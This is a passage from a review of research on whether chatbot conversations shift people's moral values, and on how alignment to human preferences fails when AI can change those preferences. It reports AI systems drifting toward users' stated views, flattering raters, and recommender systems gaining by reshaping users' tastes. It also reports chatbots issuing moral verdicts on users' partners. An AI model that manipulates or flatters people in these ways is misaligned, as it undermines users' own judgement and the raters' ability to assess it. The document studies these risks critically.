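| Conversation | Average rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
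|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the persuasion, but people can like two chatbots equally even if one is obviously arguing for something.

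### Whether the ratings would have moved anyway

The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5, so it always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Many of them would have moved that way without it because of regression to the mean. For example, a very high rating is often partly due to a passing mood, so the next one tends to be lower.

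The stable average in the neutral condition does not rule this out, because high and low ratings could both move towards the middle and cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral scenarios into those that participants had first rated above 5 and those they had first rated below 5. Straight after the conversation, neither group's ratings had changed detectably, but ratings of the scenarios the chatbot had argued about had. This is fair evidence of an immediate effect.

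Teng and colleagues' test of whether the effect lasted is much weaker, because it compares only the second rating with the third. In the two weeks between them, high ratings fell in the neutral condition, as expected from regression to the mean, but stayed about the same where the chatbot had argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two conditions narrowed.

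Suppose Mei would normally rate the teacher's behaviour at 7 but happens to give it 8 on the first day. If she then chats with the chatbot about cats, she remembers her answer and gives 8 again, but two weeks later she is back to 7. If the chatbot instead argues for leniency, she drops to 7 immediately and gives 7 again two weeks later. Her rating holds steady after the persuasion, but it would have been 7 by then without it.

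To rule this out, the researchers would need to take persuaded and neutral scenarios that started with equally high ratings and compare how much those ratings changed from first to last, but they do not report this comparison. Even the comparison they do report was not statistically significant for low ratings.

Their overall measure of persuasion has a related flaw. If someone's rating falls from 8 to 7 after the chatbot argues for leniency, the measure counts this as +12.5 per cent, but it counts the same fall in the neutral condition as −12.5 per cent. Regression to the mean can therefore make the chatbot look more persuasive than it was.

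The experiment also measured verdicts on particular acts, not general values. Someone might judge the teacher less harshly after thinking about how tired teachers get, but still care just as much about children. Opinions on punishment changed little and inconsistently. Since nobody discussed a scenario with a neutral chatbot, some of the immediate effect may have come from just thinking about the act for five minutes.

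### An experiment that assigned the direction at random

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of regression to the mean by randomly assigning how the chatbot reasoned. The 124 participants answered 20 moral dilemmas alone, and a week later discussed all of them with a version of GPT-4o. The chatbot reasoned from moral rules with about half of the participants, and from whatever would produce the best overall outcome with the rest. Two weeks after the discussion, participants answered the dilemmas alone again.

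In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, and in the other ten it would not. Comparing people's answers to the two sets gave separate scores for how much they cared about rules and about outcomes. Since both groups started with similar scores, regression to the mean should have affected them equally.

| Difference between the groups, in standard deviations | Straight after | Two weeks later |
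|---|---|---|
| Concern for rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Concern for outcomes | 0.98 | 0.73 |

About 59 per cent of the difference in concern for rules and about 74 per cent of the difference in concern for outcomes remained after two weeks. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than Teng and colleagues provide. However, participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusions. About a fifth of the people recruited also dropped out before the end.

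In a second experiment with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the effect extended beyond the dilemmas. After the conversations, participants gave their opinions on 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. The rule-based chatbot increased people's concern for rules, which was associated with less support for almost all the policies. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable indirect effect on support. These estimates come from a statistical model of indirect effects, which is weaker evidence than a plain difference between the groups. Participants also gave their opinions in the same session as the conversations, so we do not know whether any change lasted.

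### Why one effect faded and others lasted

| | Rahman and colleagues | Teng and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Helped people reason without taking sides | Pushed ratings towards the middle | Reasoned from rules or from outcomes |
| Amount of conversation | Up to ten minutes | 20 minutes on four scenarios | About 49 exchanges per person on 20 dilemmas |
| Later test | New dilemma and new questionnaire items | Same scenarios | Same dilemmas |
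| Time until the later test | Minutes | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Result | No detectable shift | Ratings still closer to the middle, perhaps because of regression to the mean | More than half of the difference remained |

Rahman and colleagues think the conversations in their study brought certain considerations to mind, which faded as people turned to something else. An argument can have a more lasting effect. If a chatbot convinces someone that breaking a promise is wrong even when it would do some good, that person can remember the reason and use it again.

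The later tests also differed in how much participants could rely on memory. Teng's and Lyu's participants could repeat a verdict they had already reached, while Rahman's faced a new dilemma and new items. The lasting effects might therefore reflect remembered answers to particular questions rather than changes in what people value.

One study without AI suggests that the aim of the conversation matters more. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to strengthen people's concern for others, which still had a detectable effect on their values four weeks later. An obvious next experiment would have people talk with a persuasive chatbot, then fill in a values questionnaire some weeks later.

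Most chatbots do not have instructions to change their users' morals, so Rahman's experiment is closer to ordinary use in that respect. But its chatbots had instructions not to give recommendations, which many people ask chatbots for.

### Moral verdicts in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such requests in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI to classify the conversations, so nobody had to read them. Among other things, they measured "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users hand their moral judgements over to the AI.

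Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the approximate rates.

| Level | Typical behaviour | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |

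At least mild potential therefore appeared in about 1 conversation in 50. Severe cases were rare, but at this rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. In the moderate and severe cases, users almost always asked for Claude's verdicts and seldom disagreed. Claude often judged people's partners, for example by calling them "toxic" or "manipulative".

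These rates cover conversations with the potential to change a user's values, whether or not they did. Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in their sample in which a user had clearly made a moral judgement that went against their own values. But their method could detect this only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It would miss, for example, a woman who left her husband on Claude's advice and regretted it a year later.

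In another set of conversations, users had rated Claude's answers. They gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential, but below-average ratings to those where they showed signs of having acted against their values. Moderate or severe potential also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear because the kinds of people who gave ratings may have changed.

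The AI classifier also had only modest precision. Its rating was within one level of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. Sharma and colleagues also analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a person who asked the AI for a verdict once went on to ask more often over the following months.

### What repeated use could do

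Whether small shifts add up depends on how much of one remains when the next conversation begins. Suppose that each conversation closes a fraction g of the remaining gap between a person's values and the AI's, and that a fraction r of the total shift is left by the next conversation. If s is the share of the gap that is closed just before a conversation, it stops changing when

s = r[s + g(1 − s)]

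which gives

s = rg / (1 − r(1 − g))

The table uses an invented value of g = 0.1, so a single conversation moves someone a tenth of the way. It shows how far from their original values they would remain in the long run, measured just before each conversation.

| Time for half of a shift to fade | Daily conversations | Weekly conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.7% of the way to the AI's values | Under 0.1% |
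| 1 day | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 week | 49% | 9% |
| 18 days | 72% | 24% |

The last row roughly matches how fast the effect on concern for rules faded in Lyu's experiment, assuming a steady rate. The shift in Rahman's experiment faded within minutes, so on these figures it would not accumulate, even with daily use.

But a small part of that shift might fade much more slowly than the rest. If each conversation raised personal focus by 0.4 points and only 0.02 of those points faded at the slower rate, the experiment would not have detected that 0.02. With daily use, it would build up to about 0.5 points if every conversation added the same amount. Rahman's results therefore show that most of the shift is temporary, but not that having such conversations every day for years would be harmless.

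A temporary shift can also have lasting effects if people make decisions during it. Someone who discusses the job offer with a chatbot might give more weight to ambition that evening and accept. By the next morning their priorities are back to normal, but they now have to move to another city. Over the years, new colleagues and a more competitive workplace might change what they value. Sharma and colleagues similarly warn that people who act on values that are not their own can gradually end up with a life that does not reflect what they care about.

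The closest evidence on repeated exposure to AI is about perception. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer each time. Over 300 rounds, they changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and became more biased themselves. People might be less willing to give up a moral conviction than a first impression of some faces.

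### The missing evidence

None of these experiments followed people's values through months of ordinary AI use. Rahman and colleagues call for studies of repeated use, Teng and colleagues for longer follow-ups, and Sharma and colleagues for randomised trials and research across many conversations. For six months, a trial could give some people an assistant that tended to raise personal considerations and others an assistant that tended to raise social ones. Participants would complete a full values questionnaire before they started and again some weeks after they stopped, so that researchers would not mistake a passing shift for a lasting one. With about 400 people in each group, the trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

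The lack of evidence on children and teenagers is more serious. Rahman's participants were all adults, and the average ages in Teng's and Lyu's experiments ranged from 23 to 40. Young people's values are less settled, so a teenager who asks a chatbot about friendship and fairness every week may have no earlier view to return to afterwards.

Assigning children to use assistants with different values for years would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead survey the same children repeatedly and record which AI systems they used and for what. Children who confide in chatbots probably already differ from others, for instance in how lonely they are, so the surveys would have to start before the children began using AI heavily.

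## Which way values would move and whether people would become more alike

Lasting changes in individuals' values add up to drift across a population only if AI systems push most of their users in the same direction, which depends partly on the values the systems express.

### The values that models express

Early research found that models answered like people in rich, liberal countries. In 2024, Tao and colleagues gave five GPT models ten questions from international surveys, on subjects such as trust, abortion and the importance of God. Researchers use people's answers to these questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to self-expression. The models' answers put them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

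Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models, mostly small or old ones and several of them Chinese. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all fell on the self-expression side, but their exact positions were unreliable. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. For 42 per cent of model-question pairs, the noise from wording and chance was larger than the differences between models. The instructions also told each model to answer as a human being, so the test may have measured how the model portrays people more than the values in its advice.

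In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten basic values. They compared these with the scores of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey, whom they sorted into five types. Their main comparison included 12 models they class as closed-source. Nine of these were closest to the rarest type, the roughly one in ten people who put unusual weight on stimulation, power and self-direction.

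Zhang and colleagues also report that answers cluster more tightly with each generation of models. This measures how consistent each model's own answers are, not how similar different companies' models are. The trend is uneven in their own figures. GPT-5's answers were more spread out (0.150) than those of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.099), and two recent Claude models had the widest spread (0.45 and 0.48).

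A model's survey answers may not predict the advice it gives. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 real dilemmas, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, from four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped these values into growth, achievement, security and care for others. Three models then had to choose an option in each dilemma. A value's winning rate is how often a model chose it over a competing value, averaged over the other three values. All three models favoured growth over care.

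| Growth's lead over care, in percentage points | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dilemmas | 12.5 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| Women's advice | 6.9 | 9.1 | 13.0 |
| Men's advice | 16.2 | 14.1 | 19.0 |
| Career advice | 18.1 | 20.5 | 23.9 |
| Friendship advice | 33.7 | 34.5 | 32.5 |

Without a figure for how people would have chosen, we can't tell which way the models would move them. If Reddit users favoured growth by 30 points, a model that favoured it by 12.5 would pull them towards care. Chen and colleagues also forced each model to pick one option and reduced each option to one value, whereas a chatbot can suggest a compromise.

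Still, the studies broadly agree that models favour novelty, independence and achievement over tradition and close ties. Rahman and colleagues link this to their finding that conversations moved people towards personal interests. The match is loose, because most of the shift they found came from self-enhancement, while Zhang and colleagues found that many models ranked stimulation first. Self-expression on the map also includes trust and tolerance, which are not selfish values. Many countries were already moving towards self-expression before chatbots, so AI might mainly speed up an existing trend.

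### How steady the pull is

A model that gave different verdicts on the same dilemma would influence its users' values less consistently. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent models' verdicts were. They ran 48,000 simulated conversations using 200 dilemmas and four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each simulated user gave one reason for an action and one against it.

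Swapping the order of the reasons reversed the recommendation in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one reversed it in 10 to 24 per cent, and the later reason then had more influence. Remarks about the weather made no difference.

Order effects would weaken an AI's tendency to move its users' values in the same direction, but not remove it. If the order of a user's reasons changes the advice in 22 per cent of dilemmas, and half of users give the reason in favour first, two users with the same dilemma would get opposite advice because of order only about 11 per cent of the time.

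Agreement with the user is a different problem, because it pushes people back towards their original views. When the simulated user stated a view first, the GPT and Gemini models moved towards it by an average of 2 to 6.5 per cent of the scale, while Claude did not move detectably. In single cases the shift reached 75 per cent. Tennant and colleagues also found that models adjusted both their verdicts and their reasons, which would make the agreement harder for a user to notice.

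The values a model expresses also depend on the situation a user describes. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, pressures such as social norms and hierarchy changed models' scores most on power, stimulation and hedonism, and hardly at all on universalism and benevolence. Models' preference for novelty (stimulation), which sets many of them apart from most people, may therefore be one of the less consistent parts of their influence.

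### Moving together and becoming alike

People can move in the same direction without becoming more alike. Suppose that three people rate the importance of ambition on a ten-point scale.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using AI | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| AI raises everyone by one point | 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| AI pulls everyone halfway to 8 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
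| AI pulls everyone halfway to 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The second row shows values drifting without homogenisation, while in the last row people become more alike but the average stays the same. What people produce can also become more alike without their values changing. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe could all send the same AI-written job application while their ratings stayed at 2, 4 and 6.

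The strongest evidence of homogenisation concerns what people produce. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which stories written with AI ideas were more alike than stories written without them, and AI suggestions pulled non-Western users' writing towards Western norms. The evidence is weaker for the subjects people discuss and the values they hold. For example, the diversity of subjects in WildChat showed no consistent trend.

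Rahman and colleagues' experiment fits the second row best. The three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction around Schwartz's circle, but the researchers detected no convergence in how people ranked their values. They also detected none in the advice participants wrote, although each chatbot gave everyone very similar replies. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, which also reflected what they had typed.

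But the experiment could easily have missed some convergence. It had an 80 per cent chance of detecting convergence only if differences between people's value profiles shrank by about a quarter. Suppose a chatbot pulled everyone a fifth of the way towards a point two standard deviations from the average. The average would move by 0.4 standard deviations, much as it did in the experiment, but differences would shrink by only a fifth. The results therefore cannot rule out the third row.

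The comparison with the control group could also have hidden some convergence, because everyone in that group who was given the same dilemma read the same AI-written text. If AI text of any kind makes people more alike, it would have affected both groups.

By the final task, participants who had talked with a chatbot had become more alike in one respect, how sharply their ratings separated their values. Two people can rank their values in the same order, for example, while one rates them from 1 to 6 and the other from 3 to 4. Relative to the control group, the spread between participants on this measure shrank by 39 per cent of its starting size. Rahman and colleagues do not explain why this appeared only after the shift in values had faded.

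### What chatbots keep when they retell a story

A chatbot could also influence values through what it leaves out. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) tested a January 2023 version of ChatGPT on material from five earlier experiments with people. ChatGPT summarised a story, then summarised its own summary, then summarised that second summary.

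ChatGPT showed the same broad biases as people. In its summaries, it kept more negative than positive information, more gossip than plain facts, and more details that fitted gender stereotypes than details that didn't. When a story mentioned a man taking an old woman's bag, ChatGPT usually described him as a thief rather than a helper. The largest bias was towards threats. In a report on running shoes, ChatGPT was far more likely to keep a warning about sprained ankles than a neutral remark about the design. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so one request would be enough to produce it.

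A newer experiment, *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), points to a different bias. It passed texts through chains of 100 steps using Gemini 3.0 Flash. Emotion faded, especially morally charged negative emotion, and texts that began with different degrees of certainty ended up moderately confident. In one news story, about 9 of 26 details survived. Readers found the relayed texts more credible but remembered fewer facts. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured how emotional the texts were, while Acerbi and Stubbersfield measured which details survived, so the newer experiment was not a replication. The two results may both hold, because a calm summary can still be mostly about threats.

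If summaries overstated danger, readers might care more about security, whereas models' stated values lean the opposite way, towards novelty. Readers might also care less about distant injustices if summaries removed moral anger. Neither experiment tested its readers' values, but both show that a model's answers to a values questionnaire may not predict which way it would move people's values.

### Higher skill and less variety

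Homogenisation could also affect how values change later, because a culture needs variety to improve. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) explores this problem for skills with a mathematical model. In the model, each person tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most copies fall short, but a few turn out better than the original, and the next generation copies those.

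Let α be the typical shortfall and β the spread of results. If N people all copy the same person, the equations imply that the best of them will, on average, differ from that person by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

A culture advances when this number is positive. AI reduces α by helping people avoid mistakes, but it also reduces β by giving different people similar help. Zhong and colleagues compare people who use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves, with people who use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the result. The table applies the reductions from one of their simulations to invented starting values of α = 5, β = 1 and N = 1,000.

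| How everyone uses AI | α | β | Average learner compared with the person copied | Best learner compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| As a complement | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| As a substitute | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Using AI as a substitute gives the best average result in the first round but the slowest progress afterwards. It still spreads because people copy the habits of those who do better, and substitute users do better on average in any one generation.

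This outcome can reverse if people mostly copy members of their own group. A group that uses AI as a complement then has time to pull ahead, and others adopt its habits. In one simulation this happened when 85 per cent of encounters were within the group, but across a wider set of runs it happened only above about 90 per cent. With weaker group boundaries, substitute use took over everywhere.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support. It assumes that AI narrows variation. It includes only one AI system and leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up each round of learning. The model concerns skills rather than values, but variation matters for values too, because moral change starts with people who disagree with those around them. If AI made such people rarer, a society would have fewer alternatives to consider. Strong boundaries between groups would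 preserve alternatives, but they could also help closed communities keep their children from encountering any.

### How researchers could detect drift

The World Values Survey could show what people valued before they had chatbots. It has run in waves since the 1980s, according to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), and the wave that Zhang and colleagues used ran from 2017 to 2022. Later waves would need questions about which AI systems people use, how often, and whether they use them for personal advice.

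Researchers could then compare changes among heavy and light users. Suppose the average rating of tradition's importance falls by 0.3 points among heavy users and by 0.2 among light users. The extra 0.1 might be due to AI, but people who take up AI may already have been losing interest in tradition. Following the same people over time would help check this. The comparison could also miss an effect, because light users learn from friends who use AI heavily. Comparing places that got access at different times, as the study of Brazilian soap operas did, would reduce both problems.

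Comparisons between birth cohorts matter most if AI mainly affects the young. Researchers should compare people at the same age, such as 20-year-olds in 2035 with 20-year-olds in 2015, because values also change as people get older. They should then check whether the difference is larger than expected from the trend across earlier cohorts.

Surveys should also report the spread of values, both within and between countries. If national averages converged while personalised chatbots made people within each country less alike, the total spread might not change. Spread is harder to measure than an average. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the changes in two groups' averages, researchers would need about 3,100 people per group in each wave. To detect a 5 per cent fall in one group's spread relative to the other's, they would need about 6,000.

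Tracking values through people's online posts would be cheaper, but AI now writes or edits some of those posts, so they could become more alike even if their authors' values had not changed.

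## Alignment to people's current preferences when AI changes those preferences

If people's values drifted, the target of AI training would drift too, because companies train their systems on people's judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and the company uses their choices to fit a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer. The company then trains the AI to give answers that the reward model scores highly, while keeping it fairly close to its earlier behaviour. The anchor, meaning the human preferences or judgements used as the target, is whatever the raters preferred when they compared the answers.

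If AI influences the values of raters, or of the public they come from, the standard used to judge the AI changes too. Suppose raters object to 30 per cent of a chatbot's moral advice one year and to 15 per cent five years later. The company might credit its training for the drop, but the raters might instead have picked up the chatbot's values. The company could check by showing the new raters the old answers. If they still object to about 30 per cent of them, the chatbot has changed. If they object to only 15 per cent, people's values have changed, though not necessarily because of AI.

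### How ratings can mislead

Training can also move people when the AI starts with no preference of its own. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give a formula for how an AI behaves after this kind of training when it has two possible answers. Say that answer A tells someone to put their career first and answer B tells them to put their family first. Under the usual assumptions about raters, the formula becomes

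odds of giving A after training = (odds before training) × (odds that a rater prefers A)^γ

where γ measures how hard the company optimises for the reward. If the AI starts with even odds, γ is 2 and 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the new odds are 1.5² = 2.25, so the AI gives answer A 69 per cent of the time. A modest majority among raters has become a larger one in the AI's answers.

If people then move a tenth of the way towards the AI in each round, and the company retrains it from the same starting point on their new ratings, 72 per cent of people prefer A after ten rounds. The rates are invented, and a γ of 1 would keep the share at 60 per cent. But the loop can shift people's preferences without any outside source of values, because it exaggerates whatever most people already prefer.

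Users may also rate an AI highly because it has already changed their judgement. In the Claude conversations described earlier, users tended to give low ratings when they seemed to have acted against their own values. Anthropic reports that users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them were an exception, and still rated their conversations favourably. Users who still believe what the AI told them have no reason to complain to the company, unlike those who regret sending an angry message.

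### A framework for changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, to protect her health. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. The assistant can follow her earlier instruction or her new one. If its developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might instead soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly.

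To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent making a series of choices. Their version has five parts:

- a set of states, s, which describe the situation in the world
- a set of preference parameters, θ, which cover everything that affects how the person judges things, including beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions, a, that the AI can take
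- a rule that gives the probability of each next state and each next θ, given the present ones and the AI's action
- a reward function R_θ for each θ, which scores what happens from the point of view of someone with those preferences.

The standard version has one fixed reward function, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Here the AI's actions can change θ, and two values of θ can give the same event different scores. Before anyone can call a policy the best, they have to decide which θ should score each step.

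A hypothetical video app plans ten days ahead for a user who likes nature films. Showing her nature films scores 5 a day. The app could instead spend the first day, which scores 0, getting her interested in celebrity gossip, and then show her gossip for nine days. Each of those nine days scores 9 by her new taste and 1 by her old taste.

| Preferences used for scoring | Keep showing nature films | Change her taste |
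|---|---|---|
| Those she holds at each moment | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 9 = 81 |
| Her original ones | 10 × 5 = 50 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |

Scoring the app by the preferences she holds at each moment rewards it for replacing her taste with one that is easier to satisfy, even if nobody intends this. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to following this rule, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

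Over n days, changing her taste scores 9(n − 1) and leaving it alone scores 5n, so changing it scores higher only if the app plans at least three days ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average score is higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to make it.

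Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets clicks now but erodes users' trust later, so a system that plans only for the short term will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

### Why the original preferences are not a safe choice

Judging by her original taste would protect the user from the gossip. But the same numbers could describe a man who finds classical music dull. An introductory lesson scores 0, and each concert afterwards scores 9 by the taste he would acquire and 1 by the taste he has now. Under the original-taste rule, the lesson loses by 50 to 9, although many people are glad someone taught them to love music. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on experiences that change what a person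 cares about, and warn that an AI tied to someone's current values could prevent such experiences.

Following a person's original preferences can also harm them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers fit it to a patient's preferences at the start of treatment. If the patient approves of his unhealthy habits of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them. Similarly, if someone starts out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that follows his original preferences will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will try to win him back. Retraining the AI periodically may not help, because he may ask for more of the same.

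This rule can push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will urge him to write, and will keep urging him after he has become a poet and hates it.

Carroll and colleagues also compare two cases with the same numbers. Before the AI influences them, the person scores being left alone at 10 and being influenced at −100. Afterwards, they score being left alone at −100 and being influenced at 100. In one case, the AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI personal trainer nags Diana to exercise, and she is glad once she has. Many people would condemn the first and accept the second, but a rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike.

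Someone could object that the numbers leave out what matters, such as whether the AI is telling the truth. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that developers could ever learn everything relevant from people and represent it in the numbers.

### Eight rules compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose preferences should count. The third column below applies each rule to the video app, assuming the user's taste would stay the same without the app.

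| Rule | Preferences that count | What the app does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each moment | Changes her taste | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Changes her taste | Ignores objections that people had before the AI influenced them |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Shows nature films | Blocks welcome changes, and can still cause unwelcome ones |
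| Natural shifts reward | Those people would have had without the AI | Shows nature films | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Shows nature films | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Shows nature films | Permits clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
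| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct, such as what people would want on reflection | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All those that people could come to hold; none may rate the AI as worse than no AI | Depends on how she would do without the app | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that every rule either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They place the usual training on human ratings closest to the final-reward rule, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters raters or hides a problem can therefore win their approval by changing their judgement. They also list this training under the myopic rule, because it often rewards one answer at a time.

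The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each rule can fail but not how often it would. In them, the AI already knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so better information would not remove the problem. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

Rules that depend on how people's values would have developed without the AI are also harder to apply to a whole population than to one user. Researchers can compare one user with similar people who don't use the AI. Once nearly everyone uses AI or learns from people who do, researchers have no comparison group left.

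### Weighing past, present and future selves

Another option is to combine sets of preferences instead of choosing one. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued in 2019 that someone whose values change should base their choices on a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. Alice could then give some weight to the self who wanted to be healthy and some to the self who wants a burger.

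In the video app example, whether changing her taste scores higher than leaving it alone depends on the weights given to her original and new tastes. Suppose that nature films would score 1 a day by her new taste, or 10 in all, and that the original taste gets a weight of w and the new one 1 − w. Changing her taste then scores 9w + 81(1 − w), and leaving it alone scores 50w + 10(1 − w). Changing her taste scores higher unless the original taste gets more than about 63 per cent of the weight.

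But if the app leaves her alone, the self who loves gossip will never exist, and it seems odd to count that self's disappointment. If we don't count it, leaving her alone scores 50, and the change scores higher only if the original taste gets less than about 43 per cent. Between those figures, the answer depends on whether we count the preferences of people who might never exist. The calculation also assumes that a 9 from one taste means the same as a 9 from another.

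Weighing the preferences of a person's current and future selves makes most sense when she is choosing for herself, as a student does when she decides whether to become a doctor. When an AI chooses for her, it could create a future self who approves of whatever it did. Giving that future self less weight would reduce the AI's incentive to do this, but it would also mean giving less weight to the new preferences of a man who learned to love music.

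### Norms for the AI's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, often for a particular situation, so preferences are too changeable to guide a general-purpose assistant. They propose that each AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, as a good teacher or doctor does, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards.

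This could separate the cases that the numbers could not. Changing a pupil's taste is part of a music teacher's job, and both teacher and pupil know it. A video app has no such job, so secretly cultivating a user's taste for gossip would be wrong, however happy the user became. Diana's case differs from Bob's because she hired a trainer to push her, while he asked nobody to make him a conspiracy theorist.

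A chatbot's role is less clear when it teaches, entertains and comforts the same person in one evening. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such systems should follow the ideal of a good assistant, but people disagree about whether a good assistant would question a user's plan to cut off her parents. AI could also change people's ideas of what a good assistant does. If users got used to chatbots that always took their side, they might agree to norms that required chatbots to do so.

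Agreed norms would still be a more stable alignment target than ratings if changing them required open debate. A rater can reward a flattering answer without noticing the flattery, but people would object to a proposal that chatbots should flatter them. This would protect children least, because they have no part in negotiating the norms and may grow up with the results.

### Alignment by socialisation

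Brennan and colleagues return to people's judgements as the target, but they propose socialising AI agents, so that an AI learns alignment from its surroundings as a child learns manners. Their proposal doesn't cover socialising people.

In their mathematical model, many copies of an agent each choose between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. People reward finishing the task in 80 per cent of rounds and obeying the rule in the rest. Only copies that made the rewarded choice reproduce. If every copy always finishes the task, the line dies out the first time people reward the rule. The line grows fastest when 80 per cent of its copies finish the task and 20 per cent obey the rule, matching how often people reward each.

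An agent that doesn't know these frequencies can learn them by counting. In one version, it finishes the task with probability

(times people rewarded the task + 1) / (all cases so far + 2)

After people have rewarded the task in eight cases out of ten, the probability is 9/12, or 75 per cent. With enough experience it approaches the true frequency.

The agent can lose what it has learned if it moves to an environment that rewards only finished tasks. Brennan and colleagues experimented with small neural networks in situations where people had never rewarded the task. A network that kept retraining on its whole history broke the rule only 12 per cent of the time after 21 rounds of task-only training per situation. Similar networks that learned only from the newest example broke it more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four rounds.

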